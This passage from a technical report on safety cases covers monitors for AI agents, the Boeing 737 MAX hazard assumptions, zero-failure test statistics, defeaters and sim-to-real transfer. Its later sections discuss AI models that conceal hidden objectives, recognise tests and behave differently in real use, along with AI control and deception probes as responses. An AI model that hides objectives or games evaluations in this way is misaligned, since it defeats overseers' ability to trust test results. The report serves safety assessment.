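The lower speed also requires a minimum level of friction. At a friction coefficient of 0.1, the robot would need 1.09 metres to stop even from 1.2 metres per second. So the monitor replaces a strict condition on the floor with a looser one and adds a *validated* claim about the monitor itself. This is usually worthwhile, but the safety case has to include the new claim.

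### Deployment assumptions in two frameworks for AI agents

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives a conditional guarantee of this kind for AI agents that use software tools to look for security weaknesses on a client's behalf. A contract lists what the agent may attack, which methods it may use, how many requests it may make and where it may send its findings. A monitor checks each action against the contract before the action takes effect. The paper proves that every sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies the contract, even if an attacker controls the language model.

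The theorem depends on the Effect Observability Assumption, which requires that every relevant action reach the monitor with a correct description and that no action go ahead after the monitor has refused it. This is difficult to arrange. A monitor inside the operating system can detect which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the agent is reading a page or submitting data. To enforce a rule that allows one but not the other, the monitor needs access to the request before it is encrypted.

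David and colleagues distinguish confidence in the derivation, which Lean checks, from confidence that the result applies to a real system, which requires separate assumptions that Lean does not check. They advise readers to interpret each theorem as "assumptions imply the guarantee".

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, put some of the assumptions into the bound itself. Their system keeps a signed record of an agent's actions, and a validator checks the record against a contract. They bound the probability that an attacker gets a record past the validator although the agent broke one of the system's guarantees. Leaving out the cryptographic details, the bound is

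P(false acceptance) ≤ P(broken cryptography) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The first error term, ε_tc, is the probability that a lasting change is missing from the record. The second, ε_dep, covers undeclared inputs, and ε_clock covers a recording clock that runs backwards. The bound is P(H) ≤ P(not A) with A split into parts. Rhodes and Kang describe the last step as essentially adding up the failure probabilities.

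Naming the error terms shows what a firm would have to estimate. Good cryptography can make the first probability negligible, but the other three depend on how the firm manages passwords, logging and clocks. The derivation also assumes that nobody has compromised the component that approves actions or the one that records them. These two assumptions have no error term and remain ordinary conditions. The proofs are sketches on paper, so this derivation has weaker support than the one that Lean checked. The validator rejected every tampered record in 10,000 trials of each type of attack, but those trials do not measure the three error terms that depend on the firm.

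Rhodes and Kang also use assume–guarantee reasoning to support the assumption that no change is missing from the record. They show that this assumption holds if a single component has the credentials for making lasting changes and must get a receipt from the recorder before each one. An auditor can inspect whether these requirements are met, although a leaked credential would still defeat them. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a badly chosen contract can authorise harmful actions, in which case the validator would correctly accept a record of harm.

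A firm should not use the conclusion of a conditional claim unless it can establish all of the claim's conditions. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) say of their own results that a deployment that cannot establish a premise "does not receive the associated theorem".

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction, and two crashes showed that those assumptions did not hold. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the movement,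 counter it with the normal controls and follow memorised procedures, all without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing based these assumptions on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and used them for all its models.

Because of the assumed pilot response, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload, rather than as the more serious "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determined how strict the requirements were for equipment, procedures and training. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A more rigorous analysis might have exposed the assumption about pilots that led to the lower rating.

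There was little evidence for the assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds. An international panel of aviation authorities found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on response times. In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing pilot responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help, while another took more than ten and judged the situation "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard class, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing kept the lower class, and the committee staff found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about the ten-second result.

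Boeing's simulator tests also left out the sensor fault that could cause MCAS to move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail. The engineers simulated only the movement itself. The NTSB points out that the pilots therefore did not have to deal with the speed and altitude warnings that would accompany the fault, or with the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. Boeing had not tested whether its assumption about how pilots would respond still held when several alarms went off at once.

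In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, rather than 0.6, and activate at lower speeds. Boeing repeated the simulator assessment and kept the rating, but some of the certification documents did not describe the change. The official accounts differ on how much movement Boeing tested. Boeing told the NTSB that the pilots had faced the maximum. According to *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019), the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, up to 0.81 degrees, and no repeated activations.

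On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), describes how the captain switched off the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser, after three automatic nose-down movements. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and stop the problem, according to ThePrint, so the assumption about response times had failed in service. The aircraft landed safely, but the captain did not tell the engineer about the stick shaker or the switches, so the people who prepared the aircraft for its next flight had no clear report of the failure.

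The same aircraft crashed the next day, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor fault, killing 157. Its crew switched off the electric trim, but by then the nose was so far down that the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to fly level. Flight data suggest that the trim was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

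The NTSB concluded that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed. It recommended that Boeing reassess the hazard with all the alerts a crew might face, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also asked the FAA to apply the first recommendation to other manufacturers' airliners, because the same guidance had allowed those manufacturers to make similar assumptions.

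## What testing can and cannot support

Even if Boeing had timed many more pilots before relying on a four-second response, a long run of quick responses would not have ruled out a slow one, because tests cover only some of the situations that can arise. Tests can support an upper bound on how often failures happen, provided that the testers choose the trials and count the results correctly.

### The limit after a run without failures

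Suppose the warehouse robot's detector misses a person with probability p in each trial, and no trial affects another. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, such a clean run is very unlikely. The testers choose a small probability δ, often 5%, and find the miss rate at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

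(1 − p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With any higher miss rate, the detector would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run, so the testers reject those rates. The result is an upper limit on the miss rate at confidence 1 − δ, here 95%. *R-BED* uses the same formula and gives these counts:

| Independent trials, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 29 | 0.10 |
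| 299 | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |

The 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

The robot's detector found the person in all 3,000 of its trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is just under 0.1%, or one missed person in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that meets 200 people a day (an invented figure) would miss someone about every five days.

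The true miss rate may be far below the limit or just under it. A detector that misses one person in 2,000 would still pass all 3,000 trials about 22% of the time. A single miss would have raised the limit to about 0.16%, and the testers would have needed about 4,740 trials in total to bring it back to 0.1%.

The 95% describes the test method, which would pass a detector with a miss rate above 0.1% at most about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular detector's miss rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely different miss rates were before the test.

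### Repeats of the same scene

The formula assumes that every trial gives new information. Suppose instead that the testers set up 100 scenes, each with its own person, position and lighting, and ran each scene 30 times, again making 3,000 trials. If the detector always gives the same result for the same scene, the test has only 100 independent trials. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, which is about 30 times higher.

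Suppose the detector always fails in 2% of scenes, perhaps because the person is crouching beside a pallet. A test with 3,000 separate scenes would almost certainly include some of these. A test that spreads 3,000 trials over only 100 scenes has a 13% chance of including none, and the detector would then pass every trial.

Repeats usually add a little information, because sensor noise and people's movements vary. The right limit is therefore between 0.1% and 3%, but without evidence about how much the repeats add, the firm should use 3%. The same problem affects tests of language models, where 3,000 prompts may be 100 questions in 30 wordings each.

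Simulation makes independent trials much easier to run. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained controllers for a small flying robot and for a cart that balances a pole, then tested each controller in newly drawn scenarios. If a controller breaks no safety rule, their method gives the same kind of limit on the probability of a violation. If it breaks one, they add that scenario to the training set, retrain the controller and draw new scenarios.

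The tested region of safe starting conditions was about 6 times the size of the mathematically certified one for the cart, and about 224 times for the flying robot. This is an advantage of testing over proof, but the limit applies to scenarios from the simulator, where every starting condition in the region is equally likely. Real flights may not follow that pattern.

### Decisions to make before the test

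A limit on the failure rate also depends on decisions that the testers should make before they see any results.

| Decision | The robot's test | If the testers leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A miss rate of at most 0.1% | The firm can pick whatever threshold the result happens to meet |
| Population | Encounters drawn at random from those at the test site | Nobody knows which encounters the limit covers |
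| Version | One release of the detector, with fixed settings | The results may mix several detectors and describe none of them |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 3,000 trials, whatever the results | The testers can carry on until they get a clean run |

Under *R-BED*, evidence supports a claim about a failure rate only if the upper limit on that rate is at or below a threshold set before the test. The threshold should reflect how much harm the firm is willing to risk. The detector meets a threshold of 0.1%, with five more trials than it needed. A threshold of 0.01% would have required nearly 30,000 trials without a failure, so a claim at that level stays *open*.

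Test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) emphasise in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Engineers often pick difficult scenes by hand, which is a good way to find faults. But the formula then gives no limit for ordinary encounters, because the scenes are not a sample of them.

The version matters because a repair can introduce a new fault. Suppose the detector fails trial 2,000 and the engineers fix it. They cannot simply add the repaired detector's next 1,000 successes to the earlier 1,999, because the repair made it a different detector. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

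Without a stopping rule, even a poor detector will eventually pass. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials in a row. But if the testers restart the count after every miss, the detector will produce a run of that length after about 19,000 trials on average. A report on the final run alone would look the same as a report on a much better detector.

### Extremely low failure rates

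Civil aviation requires far lower failure rates than one in 1,000. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

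In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. To see a single failure, testers would on average have to run one copy of the system for 1,141,550 years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and one failure would still leave the estimated failure probability very uncertain.

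Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could shorten the test by repairing each bug as they find it and using the trend to predict the final program's reliability. They used data from six programs and generously assumed that the trend would continue. For one program, the engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

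Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version fails on one run in a million and runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, the chance could be as high as about one in 100. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Testers could establish independence for an extremely reliable system only by observing how often its versions fail together, which again takes far too long.

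Faster testing can help in a few cases. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test takes only 16 days. But a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers cannot speed up its tests this way.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian method, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They showed that if testers start with essentially no information and see t hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the system will run for at least another t hours without failing. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a million hours after a test of only 1,000 must have believed before the test that the system would run for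 roughly a million hours without failing.

That earlier belief could come from experience with similar products, but such experience usually supports it only weakly. If a development method has produced n successful products and no failures, and nobody had an opinion about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product fails is still one in twelve.

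Very reliable software may still exist, but a firm cannot demonstrate such reliability by testing before it has the operating record. A firm can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the design. Under UK nuclear industry guidelines at the time, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection. The robot maker could likewise fit a bumper that cuts the motor's power on contact, although it would need evidence that the bumper and the detector rarely fail together.

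Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for. Their earlier paper was commonly read as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they reject that reading. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a planned British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years before. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

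### Adding a cautious prior belief

Few people can describe everything they believe about a failure rate before a test. In later methods, known as conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the robot's engineers can justify 90% confidence, before the test, that the detector misses at most one person in 10,000. They say nothing about the other 10%. They now want to claim that it misses at most one in 1,000. In the worst case, a "good" detector misses exactly one in 10,000 and a "bad" one misses slightly more than one in 1,000. The good detector would pass 3,000 independent trials with probability 0.74, and the bad one with probability 0.05. After a clean run, the engineers' confidence in the claim is therefore at least

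(0.9 × 0.74) / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.99.

The trials have raised the engineers' confidence from 90% to 99%. But for the stricter claim of one miss in 10,000, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90%, because in the worst case the bad detector is only slightly worse than the good one and passes the test almost as often.

Assessors can also start from a probability that a program is perfect, that is, will never fail. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that bug removal and proofs are evidence for perfection rather than for any particular failure rate. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a program is perfect and then see it handle 3,000 independent demands without failing. Under the worst assumptions about how often the program would fail if it were imperfect, the chance of a failure on the next demand is about 1.3 in 100,000.

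This figure is much lower than the trials alone could support, but most of the improvement comes from the 90% confidence, which needs its own evidence. That confidence might be reasonable for the robot's small speed controller once the engineers have fixed its rounding error, but it would be hard to justify for a detector that has to recognise people in images.

### Whether the test measures the right property

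All these calculations assume that the trials measure the property named in the claim. The extent to which a test does this is called construct validity. The robot's stopping claim requires the detector to report a person at least 0.8 metres ahead. Suppose the testers recorded a success whenever the detector reported the person at all, even at half a metre, when the robot can no longer stop. The 3,000 successes would then be evidence that the detector eventually reports people, but not that it reports them in time. A million more trials scored the same way could lower the limit on how often the detector misses a person entirely, but the testers would still have no limit on how often it reports a person too late.

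Automatic scoring can cause the same problem. If the software counts every emergency stop as a detection, the robot can pass a trial by braking for a shelf. Littlewood and Strigini noted that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether a result is correct, became more important as computers made long tests practical.

Engineers can look for such problems by causing failures on purpose, for example by covering the camera in some trials and checking that the software records a miss. They should also derive the scoring rule, including the distance, from the claim. *R-BED* requires a review of the test method before anyone relies on the results, because a record can satisfy all of its rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

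### Can behavioural tests rule out a hidden objective?

Testers can measure the distance at which a robot's detector reports a person. Some claims about AI models concern properties that nobody can observe so directly. One such claim is that a model has no hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues without revealing it to its testers. Behavioural testing means giving a model tasks or questions and examining what it does. It includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

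Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives, however well people carry them out. Their main argument is that a model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same record as one without such an objective, so the record cannot distinguish between them. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has a capability and for setting limits on bias or on failures under specified conditions.

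Seth and Sankarapu connect this to law and policy by reviewing 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and comparing the access to a model that each one presupposes with the access that outside testers normally get. In each of the seven they discuss most closely, there was at least one type of claim that outsiders could not verify. This survey is weaker than the logical argument, because they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal texts, and the ratings partly depend on their view of what access testers should have.

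The logical argument holds if the model conceals its objective perfectly. If the model sometimes reveals it, the zero-failure formula applies. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a hidden objective in each independent test would have a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without revealing it. A clean record would therefore be good evidence that the model has no hidden objective that it reveals this often. The dispute is therefore partly about how well models can recognise tests and hide what they would otherwise do. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished between tests and real use.

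But nobody knows how often such a model would reveal its objective in a test, and the tests may be far from independent. A model that recognises one test by its style will probably recognise the next hundred in the same style, just as the robot's testers learn little about other scenes from 30 runs of one scene. The model might also pursue its objective only in a situation that the testers never create. A clean record can still make a hidden objective less likely, but nobody can say by how much without evidence about how well the model could hide one.

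Aviation and medicine also rely on tests that give only probable answers, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers know the failure modes in those fields fairly well, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate. Their argument is less convincing for aircraft software, which Littlewood and Strigini say fails on obscure combinations of events. They also report that the aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could support one. Aviation is therefore a precedent for accepting critical software on incomplete evidence, but it does not show that tests can rule out a hidden objective.

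A better reply is to claim that the company's safeguards would prevent serious harm even if its model had a hidden objective. The company may then not need to know whether the model has one. This approach is called AI control. Testing suits this claim much better, because testers can play the part of a hostile model, attack the safeguards and count how often these fail. Seth and Sankarapu agree that control can limit risk as long as the safeguards work, but they note that laws often concern the model itself.

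Seth and Sankarapu propose supplementing behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier for detecting deception from the model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses in test scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But these are also test results on a sample, and a probe may miss a kind of deception that the sample did not contain. Seth and Sankarapu consider this sort of objection the strongest to their proposal. They would therefore combine probes with experiments that alter the model's internal activity, and with comparisons of the model before and after safety training.

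There is still little evidence that such tools can find hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a game in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals did better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to data. The teams differed in their access to data as well as their tools, so the result does not show that the tools were responsible.

The proposed pilot study would also leave open whether internal evidence can rule out a hidden objective. It accepts only claims that an outside verifier can check on a set of examples, such as a claim that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Behavioural tests can already support a claim like that. The pilot would show whether outsiders can reproduce the internal evidence.

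Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. They would also do so if internal evidence turned out to be no better than well-designed behavioural tests at identifying sophisticated misaligned models.

Until there is such evidence, a company should label "this model has no hidden objective" *open* in its safety case, however many tests the model has passed. It can still label a narrower claim *validated*. For example, 2,995 independent trials without a failure are enough to validate the claim that a named version takes a defined harmful action in fewer than 0.1% of tasks from a stated population. A single test that reveals a hidden objective would refute the broader claim.

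## Open claims and the step from test to deployment

The claim that an AI model has no hidden objective is open because nobody yet has a test that would settle it. The robot firm's new-site claim is open only because nobody in the trials wore reflective clothing. The firm could probably settle its claim in a few weeks, while the AI company may have to wait years for better methods. Since both claims are labelled "open", the safety case should also state why each one is open.

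### Four reasons why a claim can be open

The examples and figures in this table are invented.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Nobody has tried the detector on a person lying on the floor | Trials with people lying down |
| Conflicting evidence | In dim light, the supplier saw no misses in 500 trials, but the firm saw 4 in 200 | Finding out why the results differ |
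| Evidence from other conditions | The trials used ordinary work clothes, but staff at the new site wear reflective jackets | Trials with reflective jackets |
| No written requirement | After an emergency stop, the robot may block a fire door | A decision about where the robot may stop |

More trials do not always help. Suppose the firm pooled its dim-light results with the supplier's and reported 4 misses in 700 trials. If the miss rate had been the same in both tests, the chance of all four misses falling among the firm's 200 trials would be less than 1%, so the tests probably differed in some way. Perhaps the supplier's "dim" light was brighter, or the supplier counted late reports as successes. Until the cause is known, the pooled figure may not describe either test.

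A missing requirement is harder to notice, because no trial can fail it. If the requirements don't include keeping the fire door clear, the robot could block it a hundred times and the log would still show a hundred successful stops. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) look for such omissions by considering people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment in each phase of development.

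But a checklist cannot show that nothing is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, acknowledge that developers cannot know whether they have identified every hazard. An argument that deals with hazards one by one therefore shows only that its writers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

### Why "no failure found" does not close a claim

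A search that finds no failure is good evidence only if it would probably have found one that existed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, therefore recommend comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where e is the evidence and c is the claim. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. They usually prefer rough judgements to exact numbers here, but an example with numbers shows how the measure works.

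Suppose the firm claims that the detector misses at most one in 1,000 people in reflective jackets. The 3,000 successes with ordinary clothes are about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so they score roughly 0. The firm then runs 50 independent trials with jackets and sees no misses. A detector with a miss rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 50 with probability 0.95, while one that misses 5% of people would do so with probability 0.08. The jacket trials score 0.85 against that alternative.

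A detector that misses 1% of people would pass the 50 trials with probability 0.61, and the score against that alternative is 0.22. So after the trials, the firm can consider a very bad detector unlikely, but it has learned little about whether the detector is moderately bad. With 200 encounters a day, a 1% miss rate would mean two missed people a day.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might fail. It can undercut the evidence, for example if the trials counted late reports as successes, or contradict the claim directly, as a log of a missed person would. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing assurance cases, requires developers to search for defeaters because people building a case for a system tend to interpret evidence in its favour. One way to search is to have a separate team argue that the system is unsafe.

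Suppose an engineer records the defeater "reflective strips may dazzle the camera" against the new-site claim. Under the rules in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the claim counts as unsupported until somebody has investigated the defeater, even if other evidence favours the claim. Of the four labels used in this report, *open* is the one that applies.

If the investigation shows that the strips do not dazzle the camera, the claim regains whatever support it had. The developers can keep the defeater and its answer on record for later readers with the same worry. If the strips do dazzle the camera, the claim remains unsupported, but it may be true, because a dazzled camera might still detect the person. The developers then have to repair the argument or the robot, perhaps by fitting a filter, unless they can show that the flaw is insignificant.

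Counting resolved defeaters is a poor substitute for examining them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that would record nine resolved defeaters out of ten as 9|10, but points out that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The unresolved defeater could be as minor as a typing error in a test report or as serious as a camera that cannot detect anyone wearing a jacket.

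### When a doubt may be accepted, and by whom

No developer can remove every defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that can withstand two faults. A third fault is always possible, even if experience may suggest that withstanding two is enough. A residual doubt is a defeater whose risk somebody has assessed and knowingly accepted. Under Assurance 2.0, no credible doubt should remain that would change the decision to deploy.

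Bloomfield and Rushby show that the probability of the claim being false is at most the sum of the probabilities attached to three doubts: that the sub-claims leave something out, that the evidence is not good enough, and that a logically valid step does not apply to this system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds doubts about the deployment environment, which the developer may not control, and suggests monitoring the safety case during operation as one way to manage them.

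The risk of a doubt is its likelihood multiplied by the harm it could lead to, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort doubts into three levels:

- **Significant:** the risk of a single doubt is above the acceptable threshold, so the developers have to eliminate or reduce it.
- **Minor:** each doubt is below the threshold, but many together could exceed it.
- **Negligible:** even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold.

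Minor doubts need to be counted because many of them together can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose a firm tolerates a total probability of 1 in 1,000 for a certain accident, and each minor doubt adds at most 1 in 20,000. Ten such doubts add at most 1 in 2,000, which is acceptable, but a hundred could add as much as 1 in 200, which exceeds the limit. Doubts can accumulate like this when a program for checking software raises hundreds of warnings that people dismiss by hand, because each dismissal could be a mistake.

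A firm cannot accept a doubt in this way if nobody has any idea of its risk. For example, nobody has estimated how often dazzling of the camera would cause a miss. Wrongly classifying such a doubt as residual would be serious, because Assurance 2.0 leaves residual doubts out when it assesses whether an argument is sound. There is also no precise method for setting the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying on expert judgement for now, and Chen and colleagues list managing residual doubts among the framework's remaining limitations.

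Accepting a doubt has to be a conscious decision, and the safety case has to record it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the decision or recommendation on deployment to evaluators and certifiers, who should finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. So somebody with the authority to stop the deployment should accept the doubt, not just the engineer who built the detector. The warehouse operator should probably have to agree too, since its staff would bear the risk.

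### What changes between test and deployment

Transfer risk is the risk that a result obtained on a model, simulator or test set does not hold in deployment, where several things can change at once.

| Change | Warehouse robot | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reflective jackets | Questions in languages that the testers did not use |
| Users | Temporary staff who have never seen the robot | People who try to get round the safeguards |
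| Tools | A lifting arm that sticks out in front | Access to email, so that a wrong answer can become a sent message |
| Scale | 500 robots instead of one | Millions of conversations instead of thousands |
| Version | An update to the detector | A new model under the same product name |
| Incentives | Staff with tight deadlines learn to cut in front of the robot because it always stops | Sellers write web pages to influence its recommendations |

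A change in inputs can cause a problem that no amount of training data solves. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, consider two environments that require different actions in situations that look the same. A controller that cannot tell the environments apart will do badly in at least one of them. They propose a controller that estimates from recent experience which kind of environment it is in and acts more cautiously while that estimate is poor.

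Failures that are rare for one robot become common across a large fleet. At a miss rate of one in 1,000, a single robot misses someone about every five days, but a fleet of 500 misses 100 people a day. A fleet can also fail in ways that one robot cannot, for example when two robots block each other's view.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an oracle for judging test results that had worked well with the previous version of a system, but some requirements had since changed. They conclude that, without more information about the oracle and the requirements, this record has no value as evidence that the oracle works for the new version.

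Incentives are especially hard to test, because people may change their behaviour only after months of working with a system. Staff who meet the robot for the first time in a trial will probably keep their distance.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can react to the difference between test and deployment. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models could tell tests from real use. This ability does not by itself mean that a model behaves worse in situations it classifies as real use, but software can behave this way, as the deceptive neural networks built by Szász and colleagues did.

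Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 2,995 independent tests, only about 300 of them give any information about its behaviour in real use, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the results give no upper limit. The testers would normally not know which tests the model had recognised, so they could not make this correction precisely.

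In a better experiment, testers give the model the same task in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one made to look as much like real use as possible. If the model behaves differently, the testers know that the ordinary test results do not transfer to real use. If it behaves the same, it may be consistent, or it may have recognised both forms as tests. Using tasks taken from real use makes the second explanation less likely.

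### A bound on the cost of transfer

Engineers can sometimes replace a general worry about transfer with a calculation. Suppose that in a simulator the robot comes too close to a person in at most 2% of encounters, so its simulated cost limit is d = 0.02. The simulator assumes a floor friction of 0.5, but the real floor has a friction of 0.4, which makes the gap 0.1. Suppose also that the cost rises by at most L = 0.5 for each unit of difference in friction. Then

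deployment cost ≤ d + L × gap = 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.07.

The robot would come too close in at most 7% of encounters. If the firm can tolerate only 5%, it could improve the simulator until the gap is at most 0.06. With the present gap, the simulated cost would have to be zero to meet the 5% limit.

The values of L and the gap need evidence. The engineers might estimate L by running the simulator at several friction values and taking the steepest rise in cost. But the true cost could rise more steeply between these values or on slipperier floors. For instance, braking distance is four times as sensitive to a small change in friction at 0.2 as at 0.4.

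A suitable L may not exist. Suppose every person appears exactly 0.8 metres ahead. The robot then stops in time at any friction above about 0.33 and hits everyone below that. No finite L can describe such a jump. Distances vary in practice, which smooths out the jump, but the engineers would have to show by how much.

The gap of 0.1 covers friction only. The simulator may also be wrong about reaction times, lighting or people's movements, and the bound leaves these out unless the engineers include them in the gap. The friction figure also depends on where and when somebody measured it. If a dusty aisle has a friction of 0.3, the gap doubles and the bound rises to 12%. The 7% bound is therefore *conditional* on L and the gap, and if nobody has measured these, any claim that relies on the bound is *open*.

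### Measuring the simulation gap

A single number for the gap can be misleading, because a simulator may be accurate on a straight aisle and poor in a sharp turn. A simulation-gap function gives a separate limit on the gap for each system state and command. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) calculates such a function for the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random variation.

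Researchers choose enough sample states that every possible state lies close to one of them. For each sample state and command, they run the simulator many times and compare the average next state with the simple model's prediction. They then fit a function that lies above all the observed differences, and add allowances for random error and for the states between the samples. Engineers can then design a controller with the simple model while allowing for an error of that size.

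The random variation can cause collisions. Sangeerth and colleagues took a controller from earlier work that had assumed a simulator without randomness, and ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point. The simulated robot collided with an obstacle in 44 of the runs. They demonstrate their new method on the same kind of small wheeled robot and on a pendulum, again in simulators.

The guarantee requires limits on how much the simulator's results vary and on how quickly they change between neighbouring states. Its probability calculation treats one state and command at a time, but a robot passes through many states in one run. For the limit to hold at 1,000 of them together, a firm would generally have to add up 1,000 error probabilities. Most importantly, Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality. Their function covers only the step from equations to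 simulator, so the step from simulator to warehouse needs separate evidence.

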